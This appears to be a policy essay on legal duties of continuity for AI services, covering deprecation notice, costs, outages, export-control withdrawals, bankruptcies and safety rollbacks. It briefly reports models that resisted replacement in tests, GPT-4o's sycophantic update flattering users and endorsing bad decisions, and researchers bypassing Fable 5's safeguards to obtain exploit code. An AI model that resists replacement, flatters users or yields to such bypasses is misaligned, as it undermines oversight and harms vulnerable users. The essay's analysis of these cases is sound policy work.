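| Provider and product | Minimum notice | Example from practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, generally available models | 6 months | 184 days for the original GPT-4o snapshot |
| OpenAI API, specialised variants | 3 months | 91 days for `chatgpt-4o-latest` |
| OpenAI API, previews | None fixed; could be about 2 weeks | 92 days for `computer-use-preview` |
| ChatGPT | Altman's promise of "plenty" for GPT-4o | None in August 2025, then 15 days |
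| Anthropic API | 60 days | 61 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Google Cloud | Set by its general terms | 12 months for a software module |

API customers therefore have clearer promises and usually get longer notice than people who use the app. This is partly justified because when Anthropic retires a model, software that still calls it gets an error and may stop working, whereas ChatGPT moves a conversation to a newer model automatically. But app users have fewer ways to protect themselves, since they can't choose a snapshot or run thousands of tests. It is hard to see why 15 days was enough for them when developers using much the same model got 91.

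Anthropic now gives developers shorter but more consistent notice before it retires a model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, developers had 189 days' notice for Claude Opus 3, but every retirement announced since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days. Anthropic partly makes up for this by publishing an earliest likely retirement date for each current model, normally a year after release. A company that adopts Claude Fable 5.2 now can expect to keep it until at least 9 November 2027. These dates are tentative, though, and Amazon and Google set their own schedules for some of the Claude models they host.

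Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations* refers customers to its general terms of service, and protects only the products listed there. Under those terms, Google has typically promised 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service, unless it substitutes something materially similar. This exception could matter a great deal, because Google would presumably call a new Gemini model materially similar to the last one.

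Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reports that on 1 December 2026 Google announced further retirements, along with automatic routing for some Gemini models, and said that existing software might continue to work. Automatic routing avoids a sudden failure, but it can hide the change from a developer who missed the announcement. Anthropic's error is more disruptive and much harder to miss. It is probably best to let each customer choose in advance between an error and a substitute model.

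Anthropic has gone further than a notice period by promising, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the interests of users and researchers, as well as tests in which some models resisted being replaced. Keeping the weights makes it possible to bring a model back, but does not give anyone a right to use it in the meantime.

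The exception is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026 but kept in the Claude app for all paying users and offers through the API on request. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it chose this model because many users loved it and researchers found it unusually interesting, but it doesn't promise to do the same for other models. A regulator would have trouble turning this into a general duty, because a company that had to keep every popular model would have a reason to avoid making models that people become attached to.

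### Would GPT-4o's successor have passed the FCC's test?

The 2016 test can be applied fairly easily to AI, except for the quality that many GPT-4o users cared about most. The ratings below are estimates for GPT-5.2, which most ChatGPT users had moved to by the time OpenAI announced the second retirement.

| The FCC's condition | A version for AI assistants | Would GPT-5.2 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Similar performance and service quality | Speed, reliability and accuracy | Probably |
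| Emergency calls, security and disability access | Sensible answers in a crisis, secure accounts, support for screen readers | Probably |
| Works with key applications | Saved chats and custom GPTs still open | Yes, though they may behave differently |
| No equivalent | Similar tone and personality | Unclear, and many GPT-4o users said no |

The FCC had no reason to test personality, because a customer who switches from copper to fiber can still call the same friends. Users who saw GPT-4o as a friend were attached to the model itself, so they lost that friend when it was retired.

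A regulator could add a condition about tone, but tone would be hard to measure. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared several generations of GPT models using clinical measures and concluded that empathy had not changed, although protesters had called the newer models cold and robotic. It suggests that the protesters may have been grieving for a lost attachment rather than judging a loss of ability. Both sides could be right, since two replies can deserve the same score for empathy and still sound like different people.

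A blind comparison might work better. The provider could ask regular users of the old model to submit their own prompts and choose between unlabelled answers from both versions. The new model would be close to a substitute if they chose the old model's answers 52% of the time, but clearly not if they chose them 80% of the time. The test would not measure the value people place on a shared history, though, and someone who believes that Rui exists only in GPT-4o might reject even a perfect imitation.

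A stronger reason not to make tone a condition of approval is that the regulator would have to decide which parts of a model's personality its developer must reproduce. That would raise the First Amendment problem again. The regulator might also require the developer to restore a trait it had removed for safety. Providers should therefore have to publish the results of a comparison like this one, but approval should not depend on them.

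The FCC's newer rule would not have stopped OpenAI from retiring GPT-4o. OpenAI could have certified that another capable assistant was available everywhere GPT-4o was, and received approval on the 31st day. That would be a sensible result for someone who uses an assistant to summarise reports. But the 31-day process would have given ChatGPT users about twice as much notice as they got.

### What it costs to keep an old model

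Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. A chip loaded with one model's weights can't run another until it loads that model's weights, which is slow, so a provider has to reserve some chips for each model even when nobody is using it. Engineers also have to keep the old model working as the surrounding software changes.

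Suppose one running copy of an old model needs 16 chips at $3 an hour each. The provider keeps four copies running to handle faults and busy periods. Those 64 chips cost about $1.7 million a year. Engineering, monitoring and support add $2.3 million, for a fixed cost of $4 million a year.

Each user also needs computing for their own requests, say $30 a year. But most of that isn't an extra cost, because the same person would use computing on the successor too. If the newer model could do the same work for $25, keeping the old one would add only $5 per user. (This slightly overstates the cost, because the four reserved copies could serve some users without any additional chips.)

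| Users of the old model | Fixed cost per user | Extra computing per user | Added cost per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4,000 | $5 | $4,005 |
| 10,000 | $400 | $5 | $405 |
| 100,000 | $40 | $5 | $45 |
| 1,000,000 | $4 | $5 | $9 |

A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year. Keeping the model would cost less than a fifth of that per user if it had 100,000 users, but more than sixteen years of subscription fees per user if it had 1,000. So the number of users matters far more than the percentage OpenAI chose to publish.

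The total rises with every model a company keeps. Anthropic's list includes about a dozen models released in 2026, counting each pair of Fable and Mythos models once. If Anthropic kept releasing models at that rate and could never retire one, after five years it would have about 60 more to maintain, at a fixed cost of $240 million a year. Real costs could be several times higher, since the largest models may need many more chips per copy. When OpenAI restored its older models in August 2025, it offered GPT-4.5 only to subscribers on its most expensive plan because the model cost so much to run.

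Old models don't necessarily become cheap to run, either. In late 2025, OpenAI charged API customers $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-4o and $1.25 for GPT-5.1, and it charged the same output price for both. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, but these suggest that the newer model was at least as efficient.

OpenAI may have saved much less than the estimated $4 million by removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It kept selling other versions of the model through the API, and it might have been able to serve app users from similar capacity. An AI company that cites cost as a reason to retire a model should therefore have to give a regulator its figures, in confidence if necessary. The FCC likewise considers the financial effect of continuing a service, which is the first factor in its five-part review.

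### Comparing the remedies

Longer notice is the cheapest remedy. On the figures above, extending ChatGPT's notice from 15 days to 60 would have added about $500,000 in fixed costs. Users would have had time to save their conversations, try other models and write instructions that reproduced some of the old style. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* recommends the last two steps, and suggests asking Claude to draft the instructions from the conversations a user liked best. It also says these methods can't fully replicate a particular model. App users should get at least the 60 days that Anthropic gives developers, along with a simple way to export their chats, as Inflection offered when it turned its Pi assistant towards business customers.

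Paid extended access helps people who still want the model after that. OpenAI already tells some developers that they may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but an individual subscriber can't realistically do so. During the notice period, a provider could invite subscribers to commit to a surcharge, then keep the model if enough of them signed up. At $10 a month, about 35,000 subscribers would cover the example model's added cost. People who no longer wanted the model wouldn't pay for it, unlike the Baltimore customers who pay for Brandon Shores whether they want it or not.

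The surcharge would need limits, because a provider might deliberately set it too high for anyone to accept, or retire a model early to sell the extension. A cap based on audited costs would reduce both risks. The provider could also close the old model to new customers, as telephone companies do when they grandfather a service, and end the extension once too few subscribers remained to pay for it.

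Under escrow, an independent organisation would hold the weights and the software needed to run them, and release them to a host in agreed circumstances. Business customers sometimes make similar arrangements for ordinary software. Escrow would be more dependable than Anthropic's promise, because the provider could not change its mind. But someone would still have to pay for the chips to run the model, and the escrow agent would become a target for thieves. Escrow makes most sense for a model that hospitals or public services have built into their work, and whose weights are no longer worth much to a competitor.

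Releasing the weights publicly would move the running costs to whoever wanted the model. Few people could run GPT-4o at home, but hosting companies could sell access to it. Moxie, a companion robot for children, is a small precedent. When its maker, Embodied, ran out of money, the company introduced OpenMoxie to preserve the robot's basic functions without the company's servers.

Releasing a frontier model's weights is a much bigger step. The company can't take them back if someone finds a dangerous use for them, and the weights could reveal methods it still uses in current products. Anyone running a copy could also leave out the company's safety classifiers. Without ChatGPT's system prompt, the weights wouldn't fully recreate the assistant people remember. Release should stay voluntary, and it is easiest to justify for an old model that open-weight models have overtaken.

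## Outages, shortages, government orders and bankruptcies

Users can also lose a service that its provider meant to keep running, because of a fault, a shortage of computing capacity, a government order or the provider's bankruptcy. Notice periods do little to help these users, because the provider often gets no more warning than they do. For such cases, utility and finance law relies mostly on tools other than notice periods.

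### Outages

Regulators accept that some power cuts will happen, but they make electricity companies record how often customers lose power and for how long. Some states fine companies that miss a target. The average American customer goes without power for about two hours a year, excluding major storms and similar events.

FCC rules also require telephone companies to report and explain any outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes, such as 30,000 people for half an hour. For an ordinary telephone network, the company has two hours to notify the FCC, three days to file a first report and 30 days to file a final one. The FCC keeps the reports confidential because they could reveal a network's weaknesses to attackers, but it looks for patterns across companies.

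AI companies have no comparable duty, although their outages can be much larger. On 10 June 2025, a routine update to the operating system on OpenAI's servers disconnected many of the chips that run its models. OpenAI reported that about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests failed at the worst point. If 10 million people were using ChatGPT during half an hour of such an outage, the total would be 300 million user-minutes, more than 300 times the FCC's threshold.

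It is harder to say when an AI assistant is down than when a telephone line is. Most ChatGPT requests still worked that day. OpenAI and Anthropic publish recent uptime figures on their status pages, but each company decides what to count. A regulator could define uptime as the share of valid requests that receive a complete answer, within a set time, from the model the customer chose. If the definition did not specify the model, a provider could keep its uptime figure high during a fault by quietly sending requests to a weaker one.

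Ordinary subscribers generally get no uptime commitment, but business customers can buy firmer promises. OpenAI has offered 99.9% uptime, or about 9 hours of downtime a year, to customers who reserve capacity through its Scale Tier. Anthropic has set a target of 99.5%, or about 44 hours of downtime a year, for its Priority Tier. A provider that misses a commitment usually credits the customer's bill.

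A continuity duty could require a common definition, a public record, an explanation after each large failure and automatic credits for subscribers. It probably shouldn't require the reliability of an electricity network. A provider would need to hold many more chips in reserve to reach that level. When chips are scarce, customers would get slower service or lower usage limits all year in exchange for fewer outages.

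### Resilience rules for suppliers to banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to report serious technology failures, keep a register of their technology contracts, and have an exit plan for any supplier that supports a critical function. A bank that relied on Claude to screen payments for fraud would therefore need a plan for managing without it.

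DORA also lets EU authorities directly supervise suppliers they designate as critical. They can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes. A supplier that withholds information or refuses an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Banks that reach a model through one of those clouds may get some indirect protection.

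The UK's similar rules for "critical third parties" also took effect in January 2025. A designated supplier must map what its service depends on, test how it would cope with disruption and report serious incidents. A year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and a House of Commons committee urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

These regimes have a big advantage over a general duty because they depend on what the customer uses the service for. The same model may be a convenience at an advertising agency but essential at a bank. Governments could extend the approach to hospitals or emergency services without treating every chatbot as infrastructure. But exit plans cost money, and a plan to switch to another AI model is only useful if somebody has tested that model on the bank's own work.

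### Shortages

Gas and electricity companies decide in advance who will lose supply first in a shortage. Gas pipeline companies publish the order in which they will cut customers' supply, and the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978 gives homes, schools and hospitals priority over many industrial users. Electricity companies charge some factories less for agreeing to be cut off first. The companies also try to spare hospitals during rotating blackouts.

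Lists of critical facilities have to be accurate. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, electricity companies cut power to some gas facilities that nobody had registered as critical. Those facilities supplied gas to power plants, so the cuts made the electricity shortage worse.

AI companies ration capacity mainly through rate limits, which cap how much each customer can use in a given period. Customers within their limits can still get errors from Anthropic's API when the whole service is overloaded. The company can also change subscribers' allowances. After the government interruption in June 2026, subscribers on most paid plans could again use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly limits until 7 July. They would then have had to buy usage credits, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* reports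 that this was less time than the company had first offered.

Anthropic then reversed its decision. From 20 July it included Fable 5 in its Max and Team Premium plans at half their limits, and gave subscribers on cheaper plans a one-time credit of $100. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) attributes the original decision to worries about computing capacity and the reversal to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Competition helped these subscribers faster than a regulator could have, but they still had to plan around two sets of terms in three weeks.

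The larger difference from utilities is that AI companies rank customers mostly by what they pay, while curtailment orders also consider need. A hospital and a game studio on the same tier get the same treatment, and the provider may not know which is which. Under telephone law, hospitals, emergency call centres and similar organisations can apply to a federal programme, Telecommunications Service Priority, for a code that obliges telephone companies to repair their lines first. An AI version would need strict entry conditions, since almost every business would want to be classed as critical.

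A published order of cuts can also reduce the total harm. Suppose a provider loses 20% of its capacity, and 15% of its work is overnight jobs that can wait. Cutting everyone equally would reduce each customer's service by 20%. If the provider paused the overnight jobs first, it would have to cut the remaining work by only about 6% (5 ÷ 85). Although an order written in advance would not add capacity, it would make it harder to cite a shortage as a reason for singling out one customer, as Anthropic did with Windsurf.

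### The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government imposed export controls on both. The dispute began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon invests in Anthropic and is one of its main suppliers of computing.

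David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. Its later tests support the second claim, since every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon.

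The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. US citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept access. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality and the order took effect at once, so the company shut off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

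| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to a small group of vetted partners |
| 12 June | Withdrawn worldwide | Withdrawn worldwide |
| 26 June | Still withdrawn | Approved for more than 100 US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | Back on Anthropic's own products, with the cloud platforms to follow | Back for approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

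#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence before exporting a particular item. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

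The letter applied to people inside the United States through the idea of a deemed export. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country. It is doubtful whether letting someone use a model "releases" it, because the user types a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Commerce's reading is a considerable stretch. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The letter also relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, yet it applied equally to people with no such connection, such as a British accountant. Commerce could answer that foreign laboratories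 can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, so access gives away part of the technology.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority to impose the controls at least plausible. Controlled technology includes information needed to develop or use restricted items, and some of a model's answers might qualify. But that argument supports restricting particular dangerous answers better than it supports restricting all use of a model. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. A legal-technology company sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the case may never settle the question.

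#### What a continuity duty could have done

A continuity duty on Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running. Anthropic already wanted to keep serving its customers and stopped only because the government ordered it to. Any workable continuity law would excuse a provider that obeys such an order, since the provider would otherwise have to break one law to follow another. Fining the provider for the interruption would also give the government a second way to hurt a company it disliked.

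Telephone companies are no safer from government shutdown orders. The Communications Act lets the President close wire communication facilities, but only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. The proclamation at least makes the decision public. By contrast, the letter to Anthropic was confidential. Customers learned about it from the company, which said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

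A legal duty to users might help a provider resist informal government pressure. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. A provider with such a duty could respond by asking for a formal order, which a court could then review. This argument is weaker for export orders, because Congress has exempted them from the statute ordinarily used to challenge agency decisions.

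Customers could also have lost less. Greenberg Traurig warned businesses to check which of their tools called Fable 5 directly and which used an alias or a fallback that might lead to it. The law could require a provider to tell customers immediately which older model remained available and to refund unused service. Checking nationality would have let many Americans keep access, but only if Anthropic had already collected identity documents from a huge number of people, which seems excessive for a rare event. Large employers could instead certify which of their staff were eligible.

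Fable 5 returned with a new Anthropic classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. Under a rule that measured continuity only by whether the model was available, the 1 July return would have counted as a full restoration.

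#### Bills to let the government block models

Only rules that bind the state can protect against it. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein likewise argues Congress should set standards and a process.

As of 4 December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. None of these proposals is law.

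The bills would affect users in different ways. MONITOR would require approval before release, so a refusal would disappoint people waiting for a new model, but nobody would have built a product on it yet. Under government pressure, for example, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted organisations (Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would wait 18 months. If those orders can apply to a model already in use, the bill should require written reasons, a short time limit and a quick hearing, and should make officials consider whether a narrower restriction would work.

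### Bankruptcies

When an energy supplier in Great Britain fails, the regulator, Ofgem, can keep its customers supplied by appointing a supplier of last resort, which takes over the accounts and normally honours customers' credit balances. The new supplier can recover some of its costs through a charge spread across all households. When wholesale gas prices rose sharply in 2021, 28 suppliers failed within about a year. No one lost heating as a result, and the National Audit Office put the cost at roughly £94 per household.

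The scheme works because gas from one supplier is the same as gas from another and arrives through the same pipe. Customers of a bankrupt AI company can switch to another assistant, but they lose the old one unless someone obtains the weights, the software and their saved conversations.

Character.AI, which lets people talk with invented characters, is the clearest test so far, although it isn't a frontier assistant. After lawsuits over harm to teenagers, it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 to arrange a court-supervised sale. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users that the service would stay up for the time being, that they could export their data, and that the company would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. The company told subscribers only that it intended to warn them before changing paid features.

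Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was incorporated on 13 November, and the next day Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder for the platform, at $10 million. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid, and that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The court's original deadline for most objections to the sale was 18 November (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), about a week before outsiders could learn who was behind the bid.

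Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction with a bid of more than $32 million. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adult users keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. There is also a backup bidder. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expected to complete it around 31 December.

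Continuity conflicted with privacy throughout Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. A companion that forgets years of conversation is hardly the same companion, so a buyer needs the chats to keep the service going. But the sale would give another company what users had confided to Character.AI. The attorneys general of 42 states and territories objected, saying that the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the standard contract for bidders left out all nine conditions the states had requested. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, wanted the sale paused until the court knew whether the company had a right to the data behind its models.

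The final terms exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. That protects them from the buyer, but they lose whatever they saved unless they export it first. Adults should get a similar choice before the transfer, with a simple way to copy their data and delete the original.

China has rules for services like this one. Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, reports that they took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover AI that imitates human personality to provide continuous emotional interaction. The draft of December 2025 would have required providers to give advance warning or make a public statement when they took features offline. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) says that the final measures require providers to define security requirements for each stage of a service, including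 its termination. Defining these requirements does not in itself guarantee users, say, 60 days' notice. The measures also restrict giving users' conversations to third parties, which could complicate a sale like Character.AI's.

American bankruptcy law requires courts to consider the public interest, as well as the interests of creditors and shareholders, before they allow a bankrupt railroad to close a line. Congress could extend that requirement to AI services that many people depend on. It could also require those services to set aside enough money for an orderly closure. If a platform cost $4 million a month to run, a 60-day reserve would be $8 million, a quarter of the winning bid for Character.AI's platform. A small company might find insurance easier. Either way, the money would have to be protected from other creditors.

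A frontier provider could be too large for a rival to rescue. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, faced this problem in November 2021 with Bulb, a supplier with more than 1.5 million customers. The government paid administrators to run the company until Octopus Energy acquired it a year later, rather than moving all the customers at once. If OpenAI failed during a chip shortage, its competitors probably couldn't absorb its users either. But its models and the data centres it rents would still exist, so the quickest way to protect users would be to pay for those data centres until a buyer was ready.

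## What these duties would do to alignment updates and retraining

Providers sometimes have to change a model quickly because it is harming users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse bad decisions, then withdrew it within days. A rule that made OpenAI wait before changing ChatGPT's model might have stopped the update from reaching the public, but if the update had gone out anyway, the rule could have kept it in use for weeks.

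### Which corrections would trigger a duty

A provider can correct a model in five main ways. It can rewrite the system prompt, tighten a safety classifier, route some requests to another model, train the model further or replace it altogether. Suppose the law required fifteen days' notice of significant changes, equal treatment of lawful uses, and a transition period before a model disappears. Each correction would then trigger different duties:

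| Correction | Notice | Equal treatment | Continued supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Only if tests show many new failures or refusals | Rarely | No |
| Stricter classifier | If refusals rise noticeably | Yes, because it limits some lawful uses | Only if it blocks a whole use |
| Routing to another model | Yes, if it changes what customers get by default | Yes, if it affects only some subjects or customers | Possibly, since customers lose the model they chose |
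| Further training | Yes, if an app or alias moves to the new weights | Only if it removes an ability | Yes, if the old version disappears |
| Replacement | Yes | Only if some customers keep the old model | Yes |

The duties would most burden retraining and replacement, which are often the most thorough repairs. A provider in a hurry would have a reason to edit the prompt instead of changing the weights. That can be a good temporary measure, but the model keeps its trained tendency and doesn't always follow instructions. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

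Retraining also doesn't fix the fault for developers who call a snapshot until they move to a newer one. In the meantime, the provider can protect their users by changing the classifiers around the snapshot.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since its launch in May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training, including reinforcement learning, which uses reward signals to rate the model's responses and makes higher-rated responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and the weight given to each shapes the model's behaviour.

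The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI concluded that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to "single-mindedly" pursue human approval.

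Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users give them 4 and 9. If user feedback counts for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.6 to 5.4. If it counts for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6, and training will push the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's test results before the release mostly looked good. Its automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests that decide whether a model can launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they were also more likely to return to it daily.

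The only warnings came from OpenAI's testers and staff. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and set up a channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because the test results were good, and later called that decision wrong. Its competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

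| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The update reached all users |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | It began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback had reached free users and was due to reach paying users that day |
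| Friday 2 May | OpenAI published its full account |

The order for free and paying users comes from The Decoder (2025). In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the fault to focusing too much on short-term feedback, and mentioned that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Willison (2025) found that explanation thin, but compared OpenAI's later, longer one to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

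The rollback only partly fixed the sycophancy, because OpenAI restored its late-March version, which Altman had publicly said was also too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. ChatGPT users therefore had a milder form of the problem until OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August.

Under a fifteen-day notice rule with no exceptions, OpenAI would have had to announce the April update by 9 April and wait until about 12 May to undo it. The delay in undoing it would have done obvious harm, since the model was validating people's doubts and encouraging impulsive actions.

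It is less clear that the first delay would have helped. OpenAI released the model despite its testers' warnings, and two more weeks of the same evaluations would probably have produced the same good scores. The public found the fault in a weekend because millions of people asked the model about their own lives and posted the answers. A waiting period is much more likely to work if outsiders can use the new version during it. OpenAI has since said it may offer an optional "alpha" phase for that purpose and will treat behavioural faults as reasons to block a launch.

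### When waiting is worthwhile

The trade-off can be written as a simple inequality. Waiting *D* days before releasing an update is worthwhile if

*r* × *B* > *D* × *N* × *p* × *h*

The left side is the expected harm that waiting prevents, where *r* is the chance that the update is faulty and waiting catches the fault, and *B* is the harm the faulty update would otherwise do. The right side is the harm the existing version does during the wait, where *N* is the number of conversations a day, *p* is the share in which the harmful behaviour occurs, and *h* is the average harm per case.

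Suppose *N* is 100 million, *p* is 0.01% and *D* is 30. The existing version produces 10,000 harmful conversations a day, so waiting 30 days leaves 300,000 uncorrected. These inputs are illustrative, and even the provider would find *r* and *p* difficult to estimate.

If one such update in ten has a serious fault, and a month's wait catches half of the faulty ones, then *r* is 5%. The faulty update would have to cause more than 6 million equally harmful conversations for the wait to pay off (300,000 ÷ 0.05). That could happen, but it depends heavily on how long the fault would last:

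- If the provider would withdraw the update after four days, as OpenAI did, it would affect 400 million conversations. At least 1.5% of them would have to be harmful, which is 150 times the rate of the fault being repaired.
- If nobody would notice for 60 days, the update would affect 6 billion conversations, and a rate of 0.1% would be enough.

Waiting is therefore most useful against faults that emerge slowly, such as a model gradually making some people dependent on it. But a month of testing may also miss such a fault, which would lower *r*. The number of daily conversations affects both sides of the comparison equally, so it cancels out, and a small provider doesn't need a different rule merely because it is small.

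Short waits are easier to justify. If three days of testing catches 30% of faulty updates, *r* is 3%, and the wait leaves only 30,000 harmful conversations uncorrected. Waiting is then worthwhile even if the faulty update would do only a sixth as much damage.

A temporary fix helps too. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt within hours, before it had finished restoring the old weights. If a new prompt prevents 80% of the harmful cases, a thirty-day wait for a retrained model results in 60,000 such cases instead of 300,000. The provider can then take the time to test the retrained model properly.

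The inequality leaves out some things a regulator should consider. An update may bring benefits besides the repair, and may break customers' software through negative flips, where the new version fails on cases the old one got right. The harm per case also varies enormously, so a rare behaviour can still be the most urgent one to fix. Encouraging someone to kill themselves, for example, does much more harm than praising a bad business plan.

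ChatGPT has so many users that even rare behaviour involves many people. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. A flattering model could be dangerous for these people, though the figure does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms.

OpenAI's two changes in April fall on opposite sides of the inequality. The update was meant to make ChatGPT more useful and wasn't an urgent repair, so delaying it would have done little harm. The rollback restored a version that people had already used for about a month, so waiting would have revealed less, and each day of delay did real damage. A notice rule should normally apply to the first kind of change and exempt the second.

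### Older models and the people attached to them

A duty to keep an old model available can also keep users exposed to its faults. In its API documentation, OpenAI uses "legacy" for models that no longer receive updates. Current classifiers may still protect a legacy model, but nobody is improving its judgement.

GPT-4o shows how large the difference can become. In October 2025, the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared it with GPT-5. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to particular conditions, but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT found that GPT-5 had improved significantly in simulated crises. But paying users could still choose GPT-4o at the time.

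A provider can make an old model safer without retraining it. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a model that reasons longer before it answers, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Some of those users complained that they were not getting the model they had chosen. A continuity rule should allow such routing as long as the app tells the user about it.

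#### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Families and state governments have sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, often to GPT-4o in particular. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who killed himself in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him instructions, offered to help with a suicide note and discouraged him from confiding in them. They sued that August, blaming GPT-4o's human-like manner and sycophancy (Fortune, 2025).

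Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update. If his parents are right, the version OpenAI restored at the end of April was dangerous, even though it had passed the company's tests. A rule that presumed the previous version to be safe could likewise leave users with a dangerous one.

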